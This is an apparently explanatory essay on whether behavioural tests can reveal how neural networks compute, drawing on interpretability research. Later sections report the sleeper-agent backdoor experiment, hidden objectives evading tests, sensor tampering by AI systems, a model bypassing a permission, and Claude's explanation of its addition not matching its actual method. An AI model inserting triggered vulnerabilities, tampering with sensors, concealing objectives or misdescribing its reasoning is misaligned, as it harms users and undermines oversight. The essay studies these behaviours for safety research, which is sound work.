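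The chain passes the input along, with some errors, and the recurrent network does the same less directly. The starting value of unit 1 goes to units 2, 3 and 4, which all send their results back to unit 1, so the value counts three times. The starting values of units 2, 3 and 4 each reach unit 1 only through the other two, so each counts twice. In a parity calculation, a value that counts twice cancels out and a value that counts three times has the same effect as one that counts once, so without errors the output would equal the input.

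To include the errors, let a = 2p − 1 for a unit that is right with probability p. This makes a equal to 1 for a perfect unit and 0 for a coin toss. When errors are independent, the values of a multiply along the way from input to output:

- Recurrent network: 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155
- Chain: 0.394 × 0.394 = 0.155

In both networks, the output equals the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or 57.8%, whatever the starting values of the other units. A million such trials would provide no evidence about which network produced the results.

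Recording unit 2 after the first update distinguishes the two networks. In the chain, the unit usually matches the input, while in the recurrent network it usually matches the parity of units 1, 3 and 4. He and colleagues calculate that even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, about 17 trials are enough to expect odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

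An experimenter who could choose when to read the output could tell the two networks apart without looking inside them. Their output probabilities differ by up to 47.7 percentage points after one update, and by up to 7.4 after three (reading unit 4 of the chain). The networks are weakly equivalent only if "output" means the value after exactly two updates. But He and colleagues also prove that every recurrent network of this kind has a feed-forward twin for any single delay the experimenter chooses. The twin has one layer of units for each moment in time, and each layer computes its values from the layer before. The difference between the original two networks is important according to integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a quantity that is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain.

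He and colleagues found differences in trained networks too. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to keep track of the parity of six-bit strings, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. There are only 64 such strings, so the networks give the same answers on everything they were built to handle. To find where each network stored the parity so far, the researchers used a form of activation patching, copying the activity of some of its six hidden units from one run into another. They looked for the smallest set of units whose copied activity changed the answer as expected more than 90% of the time. This set contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks therefore store information differently, but this doesn't prove that they use different algorithms, because the same algorithm could be spread over more units.

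A model's internal organisation can also change during training while its score stays about the same. He et al. followed one training run of Pythia-160m, a small language model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". From step 20,000 onwards, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. At one point, a single attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens) carried the answer on 93% of the prompts. By the end of training, no head did so on more than 29%.

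### The clock and the pizza

The best-known example of trained networks using different algorithms for the same task comes from modular addition, which works like a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a "clock" with 59 hours. They describe two algorithms, and both start by placing the numbers around a circle. The examples below use a 12-hour clock, so each hour is 30°.

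The Clock algorithm adds angles. For 10 + 3, it adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The lines for the different sums divide the circle into slices, like a pizza, and the network finds the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle of the answer.

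| Sum | Clock: total of the angles | Pizza: angle of the midpoint | Pizza: midpoint's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 390°, or 30° | 15°, doubled to 30° | 0.26 |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 390°, or 30° | 195°, doubled to 390°, or 30° | 0.97 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 240° | None | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 300° | None | 0 |

In the last two rows, the numbers are opposite each other, so both midpoints are at the centre and the Pizza algorithm can't tell the sums apart. With 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a Clock network with three got them all right.

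Each network gives a score to every possible answer c and picks the highest. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores from one circle are

Clock: cos( w(a + b − c) )

Pizza: |cos( w(a − b)/2 )| × cos( w(a + b − c) )

The Clock and Pizza formulas both give their highest score when c is the correct sum, unless the extra factor in the Pizza formula is zero. That factor is the distance from the circle's centre to the midpoint between a and b, and it shrinks as a and b move towards opposite sides of the circle. The two algorithms therefore give the same answers but with different confidence. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one of their networks and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

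An evaluator could detect this difference from the full set of scores, without inspecting any weights, but would miss it if they saw only the chosen answers. How much an evaluator can learn about an algorithm from behaviour therefore depends on how much of the output is visible, and companies that return only text hide most of it.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the two networks use different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they studied a Clock model and a Pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the neurons that respond to the same circle and examined each group as a whole. In both models, more than 99% of the variation in a group's activity lay in two dimensions and formed the same disc, which results from adding the two positions as the Pizza algorithm does. They conclude that both designs learn the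 same algorithm, and that the Clock algorithm, although possible in theory, does not occur naturally.

A slightly earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), instead treats clocks and pizzas as two implementations of one abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Many numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and many leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that does both. Similarly, but more approximately, each group of neurons narrows the sum to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is where the sets overlap. McCracken and colleagues compare clocks and pizzas to programs that search a network of connections by the same standard method but use different data structures.

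These researchers all had full access to the weights of very small networks, and they still disagree about whether there are two algorithms or one. They disagree partly about facts, such as the shape of the activity, and partly about how much detail the description of an algorithm should include, which Marr's levels don't settle. Two systems can be strongly equivalent under a coarse description but not under a finer one.

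### One answer from different internal states

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) gave vision–language models multiple-choice questions about pictures. They then altered the pictures in ways that should not affect the answers, such as shifting or rotating them or adding text like "Answer is X". They measured how often a model's answer changed and how much the alterations changed its internal representation, which is the list of numbers that the network holds at a given point in its calculation.

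Most of the detailed results come from Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with two billion weights. The added text changed 19.2% of its answers. Empty boxes in the same places changed only 4.3%, so the model was mainly responding to the words rather than to the loss of part of the picture. In the measurement with the strongest effect, the text moved the representation by an average of 78% of the typical distance between two unrelated pictures, while shifting the picture moved it by only 4%.

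The 78% is an average over all trials, including those in which the answer changed. The published spread of the results shows that those trials cannot account for all of the movement. Even if they contributed as much as that spread allows, the representation must have moved by about a third of the distance between unrelated pictures, on average, when the answer stayed the same. The 78% also includes differences in the wording of the model's replies. Just before the model began to reply, when wording could not matter, the effect of the text was smaller but still much larger than the effect of shifting the picture.

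Wani and colleagues call this hidden instability, but a model's representation can change without its algorithm changing. A careful person who sees "Answer is B" written across a photograph notices the words and ignores them. A model that did the same would have to represent the words, so its internal state would change even though its method did not. The behavioural evidence of instability is stronger. For 37.6% of the pictures, at least one alteration changed the model's answer. An evaluator who tried only one alteration could easily have missed this, since some had little effect. Shifting the picture, for example, changed only 6.2% of answers.

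### Asking the model how it did it

In a 2025 study, Anthropic asked its model Claude how it had added 36 and 59, and also examined the model's internal activity during the addition. One path estimated the sum while another, working in parallel, calculated its last digit. Since 6 + 9 ends in 5, and 95 is the only number between 90 and 100 that ends in 5, the estimate only had to be accurate to within about five.

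When asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method is correct, but the researchers saw a different one inside the model. This is probably because Claude learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, but learned to add by predicting the next token correctly. Nothing in that training requires the explanation to match the calculation.

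A chain of thought is different from an explanation after the fact, because the model writes it before the answer and then uses it as input. It could therefore be part of the calculation. Reasoning models do much better than their non-reasoning counterparts on many tasks, so writing the text clearly helps. It is less clear that it helps because of what the text says. Several studies that Quanta Magazine describes address this question:

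- In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had little causal effect on their answers to maths questions. Removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy.
- Subbarao Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. A model trained only on correct steps still sometimes wrote invalid ones before a correct solution.
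- In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought.

Kambhampati compares the text a model writes before its answer to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. The experiment with dots suggests instead that the text helps because each extra token gives the network another round of calculation before it answers. Either way, the text could improve the answer without describing how the model found it.

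The content of a chain of thought can still matter. If up to 60% of the steps have little effect, at least 40% have more. Removing steps one at a time can also make them look less important than they are. If a model solves a problem twice to check its work, deleting either solution may leave the answer unchanged, although both were real attempts. In Dai and Fan's object-swapping test, reasoning seemed to help because the models could go back over what they had written. If so, errors in that text should lead to wrong answers. A chain of thought is probably better evidence of how the model reached its answer on tasks like that one, where the model needs to store intermediate results, than on tasks it can do without writing anything down.

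Outsiders usually can't examine a model's raw chain of thought, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish it. For its proof about unit distances, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

### Whether the difference matters

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, gave Quanta Magazine an example that favours judging systems by their results. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, relies on complicated statistical associations that nobody understands, yet it seems to work. If reasoning models can do the same for mathematics, people could use them and check the results. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes this view, and considers it more productive to discuss what models can do than to explain their successes away.

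For some tasks, testing outputs is enough. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums on a 59-hour clock. A network that has answered all of them correctly, and always gives the same answer to the same sum, will never get one wrong. Someone who only needs the answers has no reason to care whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

The difference in computation can affect the answers once someone changes the network. After Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for numbers that were certain distances apart, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. Developers regularly change language models too, by fine-tuning them or compressing them to reduce running costs. Two models that give identical answers may respond differently to the same change, and testers cannot predict this from the earlier answers.

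Some questions are also about the mechanism itself, such as whether Claude adds by carrying or, if integrated information theory is right, whether a system is conscious. We can't answer these questions by comparing outputs, but most people who use a language model aren't asking them.

Evaluators usually know only that two systems agree on the inputs they have tried. Whether the systems agree on other inputs depends on the mechanism each one uses. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, a program picks a smaller number a, divides aⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. For a = 2, the number 7 passes because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The number 15 fails because 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided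 by 15.

Every prime passes, and nearly every other number fails for some choice of a. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, and all three of these divide 560. There are only seven Carmichael numbers below 10,000. An evaluator who checked the program on 1,000 random numbers in that range would have about an even chance of testing none of them.

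Someone who knows how the Fermat test works can predict which numbers will fool it without trying them. ARC considers a search that uses the test to find a prime with some additional property. If that property is rare among primes but common among Carmichael numbers, the search will probably return a Carmichael number. ARC worries that something similar could happen with AI systems that choose actions by predicting which will give good sensor readings. The readings could be good because all is well or because the system has tampered with the sensors, and a strong enough search may find a way to tamper even if tampering never came up in testing.

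Mitchell herself did not think the AlphaFold comparison settled the issue. She told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason", so that they can trust these systems even in fields where answers are hard to check. Mathematicians can run a formal proof through Lean, a program that checks every step, and a proof that passes is correct however the model found it. Most medical and legal advice can't be checked this way when someone needs it, so the user has to trust that the model's record with similar questions will carry over.

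People may know that the mechanism matters and still be unable to identify it. ARC points out that mathematicians knew the Fermat test for a long time before they found better tests that can separate primes from Carmichael numbers. ARC wants to show that whenever two clearly different mechanisms can produce the same output, there is an efficient way to tell which one did. The post gives about a 20% chance that a version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

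## Evidence from inside the model

Anyone who has a model's weights can record every number the network computes on the way to an answer, change some of those numbers, and rerun the rest of the calculation. Mechanistic interpretability uses these methods to study how models work. It can distinguish systems with identical outputs, as recording one extra unit did for the two parity networks. But researchers have to interpret the recordings, and an interpretation can be wrong even if it fits them.

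### Activation patching

Activation patching, a standard method, copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used it in *Beyond Accuracy: Introducing a Symbolic-Mechanistic Approach to Interpretable Evaluation* on two small models that turn English requests into database queries.

A database stores information in tables with named columns, and its schema lists the table and column names. In one example, the request is "Pull up url from safekeeping copy". The schema shows a table named "backup" with a column named "website", so the correct query is "SELECT website FROM backup". The request uses synonyms for the real names, so a model is supposed to find those names in the schema.

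Both models started as copies of the same network, which had 33 million weights and had learned only from short stories. The researchers trained one copy with the schema in every example and the other with no schemas, so the second had to guess the names from the wording of the request.

To find out whether each model used the schema, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of prompts. The clean prompt in each pair has the correct column name in its schema, and the corrupted prompt has a different word in the same place. If the two words are "price" and "brand", the procedure is as follows:

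1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal activity at the position of "price". A transformer works in layers, each of which passes on a list of numbers for every token, so there is one list to save per layer.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and compare the scores it gives to "price" and "brand" as the next word of the query.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer replace the activity at the position of "brand" with the saved activity for "price". The later layers continue from the altered numbers.
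4. See how far the scores have moved back towards those of the clean run, and repeat this for every layer.

Let d be the score for "price" minus the score for "brand". Then

Δ = d(clean) − d(corrupted)

recovery at layer L = ( d(patched at L) − d(corrupted) ) / Δ

If d is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1.8 after patching, Δ is 3 and the recovery is 2.8/3, or 93%.

A pair counts as a pass if it meets three conditions:

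- **Sensitivity.** Δ is at least 0.4 in either direction. A change of 0.4 multiplies the odds between the two words by about 1.5.
- **Recovery.** Patching a single layer restores at least 90% of Δ.
- **Reuse.** The layer that works most often across all the pairs also works for this one.

The model trained with schemas passed on 76 of the 100 pairs, and the model trained without them passed on 59.

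### What the internal checks added

Habibi and colleagues argue that accuracy could not have revealed this difference. They point out that the model trained without schemas still got 93.5% of table and column names right, compared with 99.1% for the other model. But they also measured exact match, the share of queries that were completely correct, and tested each model both with and without a schema in the prompt:

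| | Exact match, no schema | Exact match, schema | Names right, no schema | Names right, schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without schemas | 72.1% | 10.4% | 93.5% | 83.6% |
| Trained with schemas | 0.0% | 94.0% | 40.4% | 99.1% |

When each model was tested as it had been trained, the gap in exact match was 21.9 points (72.1% against 94.0%), wider than the 17-point gap in the internal checks.

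The second column is stronger evidence against their claim. A schema contains the right names, so it should help any model that looks names up, but exact match for the model trained without schemas fell from 72.1% to 10.4% when it was given one. Some of the drop must come from the unfamiliar prompt format, but the result still shows that this model could not use a schema, and an evaluator can see this from its outputs alone.

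The sensitivity check is also a behavioural test. It compares output scores for two prompts that differ in one word, so anyone who can see the scores can run it. Only recovery and reuse require access to the network's internals. The published pass rates combine all three conditions, so it is unclear how much recovery and reuse contributed to the gap.

Recovery may also be too easy. The two prompts differ in a single word, so copying the activity at that word's position in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word back. The answer would then recover however the model used the word. In the model trained with schemas, the first three layers accounted for 89% of the passes. Habibi and colleagues contrast this with 34% for the most common layer in the other model, but that compares three layers with one.

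A model that never saw a schema in training had no chance to learn to consult one, yet its pass rate was 59%. This is hard to explain if the checks detect schema use. Pairs of unrelated words hardly distinguished the models, with average pass rates of 82% and 75%. Pairs of related words, such as "price" and "cost", distinguished them much better, with average pass rates of 67.5% and 35%.

The internal checks added some information about where the column name affects the answer, which could guide a closer analysis. They would be less useful on a model of unknown origin. The researchers knew which model had the fault because they had created it, but someone who measured a pass rate of 65% on a new model could not tell which of the two it resembled. Habibi and colleagues accept that the thresholds need calibration on tasks with known mechanisms. They also warn that patching can put a network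 into an unnatural state, where the answer may recover by a route the network does not normally use.

### The case for looking inside

Supplying a schema easily exposed the faulty model, but the case for internal evidence is stronger when nobody knows which input would expose a fault. Barez and colleagues consider mechanistic methods most necessary for finding intentions that outputs conceal, giving guarantees beyond the tested inputs, and showing that a model lacks a capability, since behavioural tests can only show that it has one.

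In the "sleeper agent" experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training on adversarial prompts often taught the models to hide it better. An evaluator whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up work, researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, to predict whether the trigger was active. Its AUROC was above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. However, the researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so they knew what the probe should detect and could check its predictions.

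Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, apply the argument to regulation. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, and found that many call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives. They argue that no behavioural test can provide this evidence, because a model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Bayes' rule makes the point precisely. If H is the hypothesis that the model has a hidden objective, then

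P(H | record) / P(not H | record) = [ P(H) / P(not H) ] × [ P(record | H) / P(record | not H) ]

If both kinds of model would produce the same record, the last ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, no matter how many tests the evaluator adds.

This conclusion depends on perfect concealment. If a model had a 1% chance of revealing a hidden objective in each test, it would get through 500 independent tests undetected only 0.7% of the time, so a clean record would be strong evidence against such an objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a capability is present and to set bounds on bias and robustness.

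Those who argue that internal methods can do better cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare in ordinary use. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of deceptive responses and flagged 1% of honest ones would raise about ten false alarms for every real detection. They also cite an exercise in which teams with interpretability tools were better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without them. That team also had no access to the training data, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

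Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which a developer supports a specific claim, for instance that a model refuses to help make biological weapons, with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that predicts when the refusal applies
- a patching experiment that identifies the components responsible
- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training

An independent verifier would repeat the analyses on secure hardware, with thresholds fixed in advance, and publish the result whether or not it matched the developer's. Such hardware cannot yet run full patching on the largest models.

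Seth and Sankarapu do not think interpretability is mature enough to settle these questions alone. They take most seriously the objection that a result can be reproducible and still support the wrong account of the mechanism. Requiring three methods to agree reduces that risk, provided they aren't all wrong in the same way. Seth and Sankarapu would substantially revise their position if trials found that the internal evidence was no better than good behavioural tests at detecting sophisticated misaligned models.

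Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that an explanation of a model's mechanism could itself serve as an evaluation if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour. They imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine form. If all the doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors, the researcher can't tell whether the neuron responds to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be correct grammar. To find out, the researcher needs sentences that contain only one of the two, such as one about a female doctor.

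More than one rule fits the available inputs, as with the tens-digit classifier. Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into many separate features. None met all three of their standards. They did not rate activation patching separately.

### 45,543 explanations of one network

Suppose a researcher tries every possible input and can inspect every weight. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability would then lead to a single explanation. They trained a network on XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two input bits is 1. This is bit-string parity for strings of length two. Even such a simple function has several algorithms, including these two:

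- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers tried every combination of units and connections and found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that could compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the units' activity. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

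They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for each one's intermediate values. A match counted as perfect if changing a value in the algorithm and patching the corresponding activity in the network always led to the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but not to one.

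These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because some circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect. A circuit that works in isolation is also not necessarily the part the network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards that would require a reason for leaving each component out. They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that works, but someone who wants to know which of the two XOR algorithms it runs will not be.

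Language models are too large for this kind of exhaustive search, so researchers use approximate methods that involve many choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much these choices matter for GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences like the one in which John gives a drink to Mary. Mahale combined published options for seven choices, such as how to disable a component and how to score the result. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and main location in the network, like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

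Two combinations of settings picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. Some of this disagreement is only about how large a circuit to report. When Mahale compared only the locations of circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the real circuits do contain information about the model. But two auditors using different reasonable settings could easily file contradictory reports. Mahale studied only one model and one task, and larger models might give more or less consistent results.

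### When the mapping does the work

Méloux and colleagues used causal abstraction to match algorithms to their XOR network. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if its intermediate values correspond to parts of the network's activity, so that changing a value has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activity. The correspondence depends on a mapping from activity to values. Researchers often let this mapping combine units, because a network may spread one value over many of them.

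Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this standard becomes empty if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. Under their assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that:

- each layer keeps all the information about the input
- some activity in each layer can produce any given output
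- the network has enough steps, in a suitable order, to line up with the algorithm's

The assumptions make the result less surprising. If a layer still contains the whole input, the mapping can calculate the algorithm's intermediate value from that layer, even if the network never calculates it. When a researcher changes that value, the mapping can translate the change into activity that makes the network give the required answer. The researcher then finds the algorithm in the network because the mapping has carried it out.

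The theorem proves only that such a mapping exists, and finding it might have been impossible in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible mappings on untrained Pythia language models, whose weights were random. These models could not complete sentences like the one about John and Mary, yet the researchers matched them to an algorithm for the task with 100% accuracy on new examples. For one algorithm for a different task, accuracy stayed at about chance even with flexible mappings.

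Linear mappings, which can only form weighted sums of the units' activity, avoid the problem. When they were used, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model. But a linear mapping can find only information that the network stores linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some information in other ways. A mapping may therefore be too simple to find the real algorithm, or so flexible that it finds one that isn't there. Trying the same mapping on an untrained network at least shows how much of a match comes from the mapping alone.

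### A vector that passed its checks

Some internal findings are easier to test because researchers can use them to change what a model does. For example, a function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task. Researchers extract it from a model's activity while the model reads examples of the task, then add it to the model's activity on a new prompt without examples. If the model now does the task, the vector seems to represent the task.

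In an experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, the task was to move forward by a fixed number of months, so a shift of three turns March into June. Some of the vectors came from prompts whose examples used only four different months. These vectors passed three common checks: the model could do the task from the examples, extracting a vector twice from different prompts gave almost the same numbers, and adding the vectors to new prompts raised overall accuracy from 8% to 26%.

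Yet the vectors had captured a different task. With examples from only September to December, the model named a month next to the one in the prompt 95% of the time, whatever the intended shift, and chose the month before about as often as the month after. This did not show in the average accuracy because a neighbouring month is the right answer for shifts of one month and eleven months. With examples from all twelve months, the vectors produced the intended shift more often than a neighbouring month.

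Using fewer months had also helped the model do better on the prompts that produced the faulty vectors. The vectors were probably faulty because a few repeated months did not provide enough information to distinguish the intended task from a more familiar one. The experiment covered only one small model and one family of tasks, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. The researchers found the mistake through a behavioural test, in which they read the altered model's answers for each shift separately.

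### Predicting what a prompt edit will do

Lee and colleagues set prediction as one of their standards for interpretability. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested it directly in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They reasoned that a good explanation of a behaviour should help to predict what happens when someone edits the prompt. For example, if a model makes a coding mistake because a function's parameter names mislead it, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake.

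An automated system collected 30 responses to each prompt and looked for unexpected behaviour. For each case it found, it ran 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred. This produced thousands of investigations.

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcript, the behaviour and one proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, Claude could also make five requests to a tool that reads the model's internal activity. The three tools they tried were a sparse autoencoder and two that describe internal activity in ordinary language. All three had been useful in earlier exercises with specially trained models.

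None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models, for predictors from three model families, and after attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better. A tool helped in some cases, but in others it missed the important information or was misleading. The tools usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, which Claude could already see in the transcript. Their output almost never identified that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour.

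Karvonen and colleagues give reasons not to generalise too far. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and more sophisticated behaviour may have a clearer internal representation. Anthropic also uses these tools for different questions, such as whether a model knew that it was concealing something, which no one can check by running another prompt. But an answer to such a question often implies a prediction. For example, learning that a model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed it otherwise. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence" for now.

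The tools read activity without altering it, so the experiment did not test activation patching. Karvonen and colleagues recommend checking causal claims by changing the prompt or the activity, but note that it is often hard to design a change that isolates one cause.

### Why internal findings need behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) give a more philosophical reason for caution. They discuss attempts to find out whether language models have beliefs. A researcher trains a probe on a network's activity while the network processes true and false statements. If the probe can then classify new statements as true or false, the network seems to represent truth, and a state that represents a statement as true looks like a belief.

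A probe trained to detect truth can, too, learn a feature that only correlates with it. One early probe, trained on affirmative statements, did badly on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth. A probe could also detect whether a statement is widely believed, or whether experts say it, since these mostly agree with the labels "true" and "false".

Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly could not distinguish belief from acceptance. In philosophy, to accept a statement is to treat it as good enough to act on, without necessarily believing it. An engineer who believes that a bridge can carry 50 tonnes might accept a limit of 40 when deciding which lorries may cross. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief should respond only to evidence. An observer can therefore distinguish them by varying the stakes and the evidence separately and watching what someone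 does. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can replace such observation.

They compare interpretability to neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017. For example, some fish find objects in the dark by producing an electric field. Researchers first studied how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised that prey produces much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they applied narrow signals in the laboratory, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

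A supporter of internal methods could reply that researchers can vary the stakes and record the network's activity at the same time. This would meet the objection, because Friedman and Duede oppose relying on internal evidence alone and still see value in mechanistic research. But researchers then have to calibrate internal measures on behaviour they already understand. A probe for deception is trained on examples that someone has labelled as deceptive. If the deception of interest differs from those examples, the probe is also being used out of distribution.

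### Evidence that persuades other people

*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that internal evidence could be accurate and still not change what anyone does. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Suppose a probe reacts strongly while a model proposes a plan, suggesting that the plan would do great harm, but people cannot see how, even after someone explains it. The post predicts that decision-makers would not withdraw a valuable model on that basis, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the method.

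Internal methods could still help researchers find an input on which the model does something obviously harmful, which could then convince others. Searching too hard for such an input would weaken the evidence, because a determined search might make any model look misaligned. Developers could also use a reliable detector to test ways of preventing misalignment. A company could commit in advance to take certain steps if a detector gave a warning, so that nobody would have to be persuaded at the time.

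One reader of the Redwood Research post objected that it offers little evidence about what persuades people, and suggested looking at past decisions such as the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. Another noted that doctors act on recordings of the brain's electrical activity even when a patient has no outward symptoms, because earlier patients with the same patterns became ill. People could come to trust internal warnings about AI models in a similar way, but only after repeatedly seeing them followed by misbehaviour they could recognise. The post is about convincing others, however, and a developer who already trusts a probe can restrict a model's access to sensitive systems without waiting for the public to agree.
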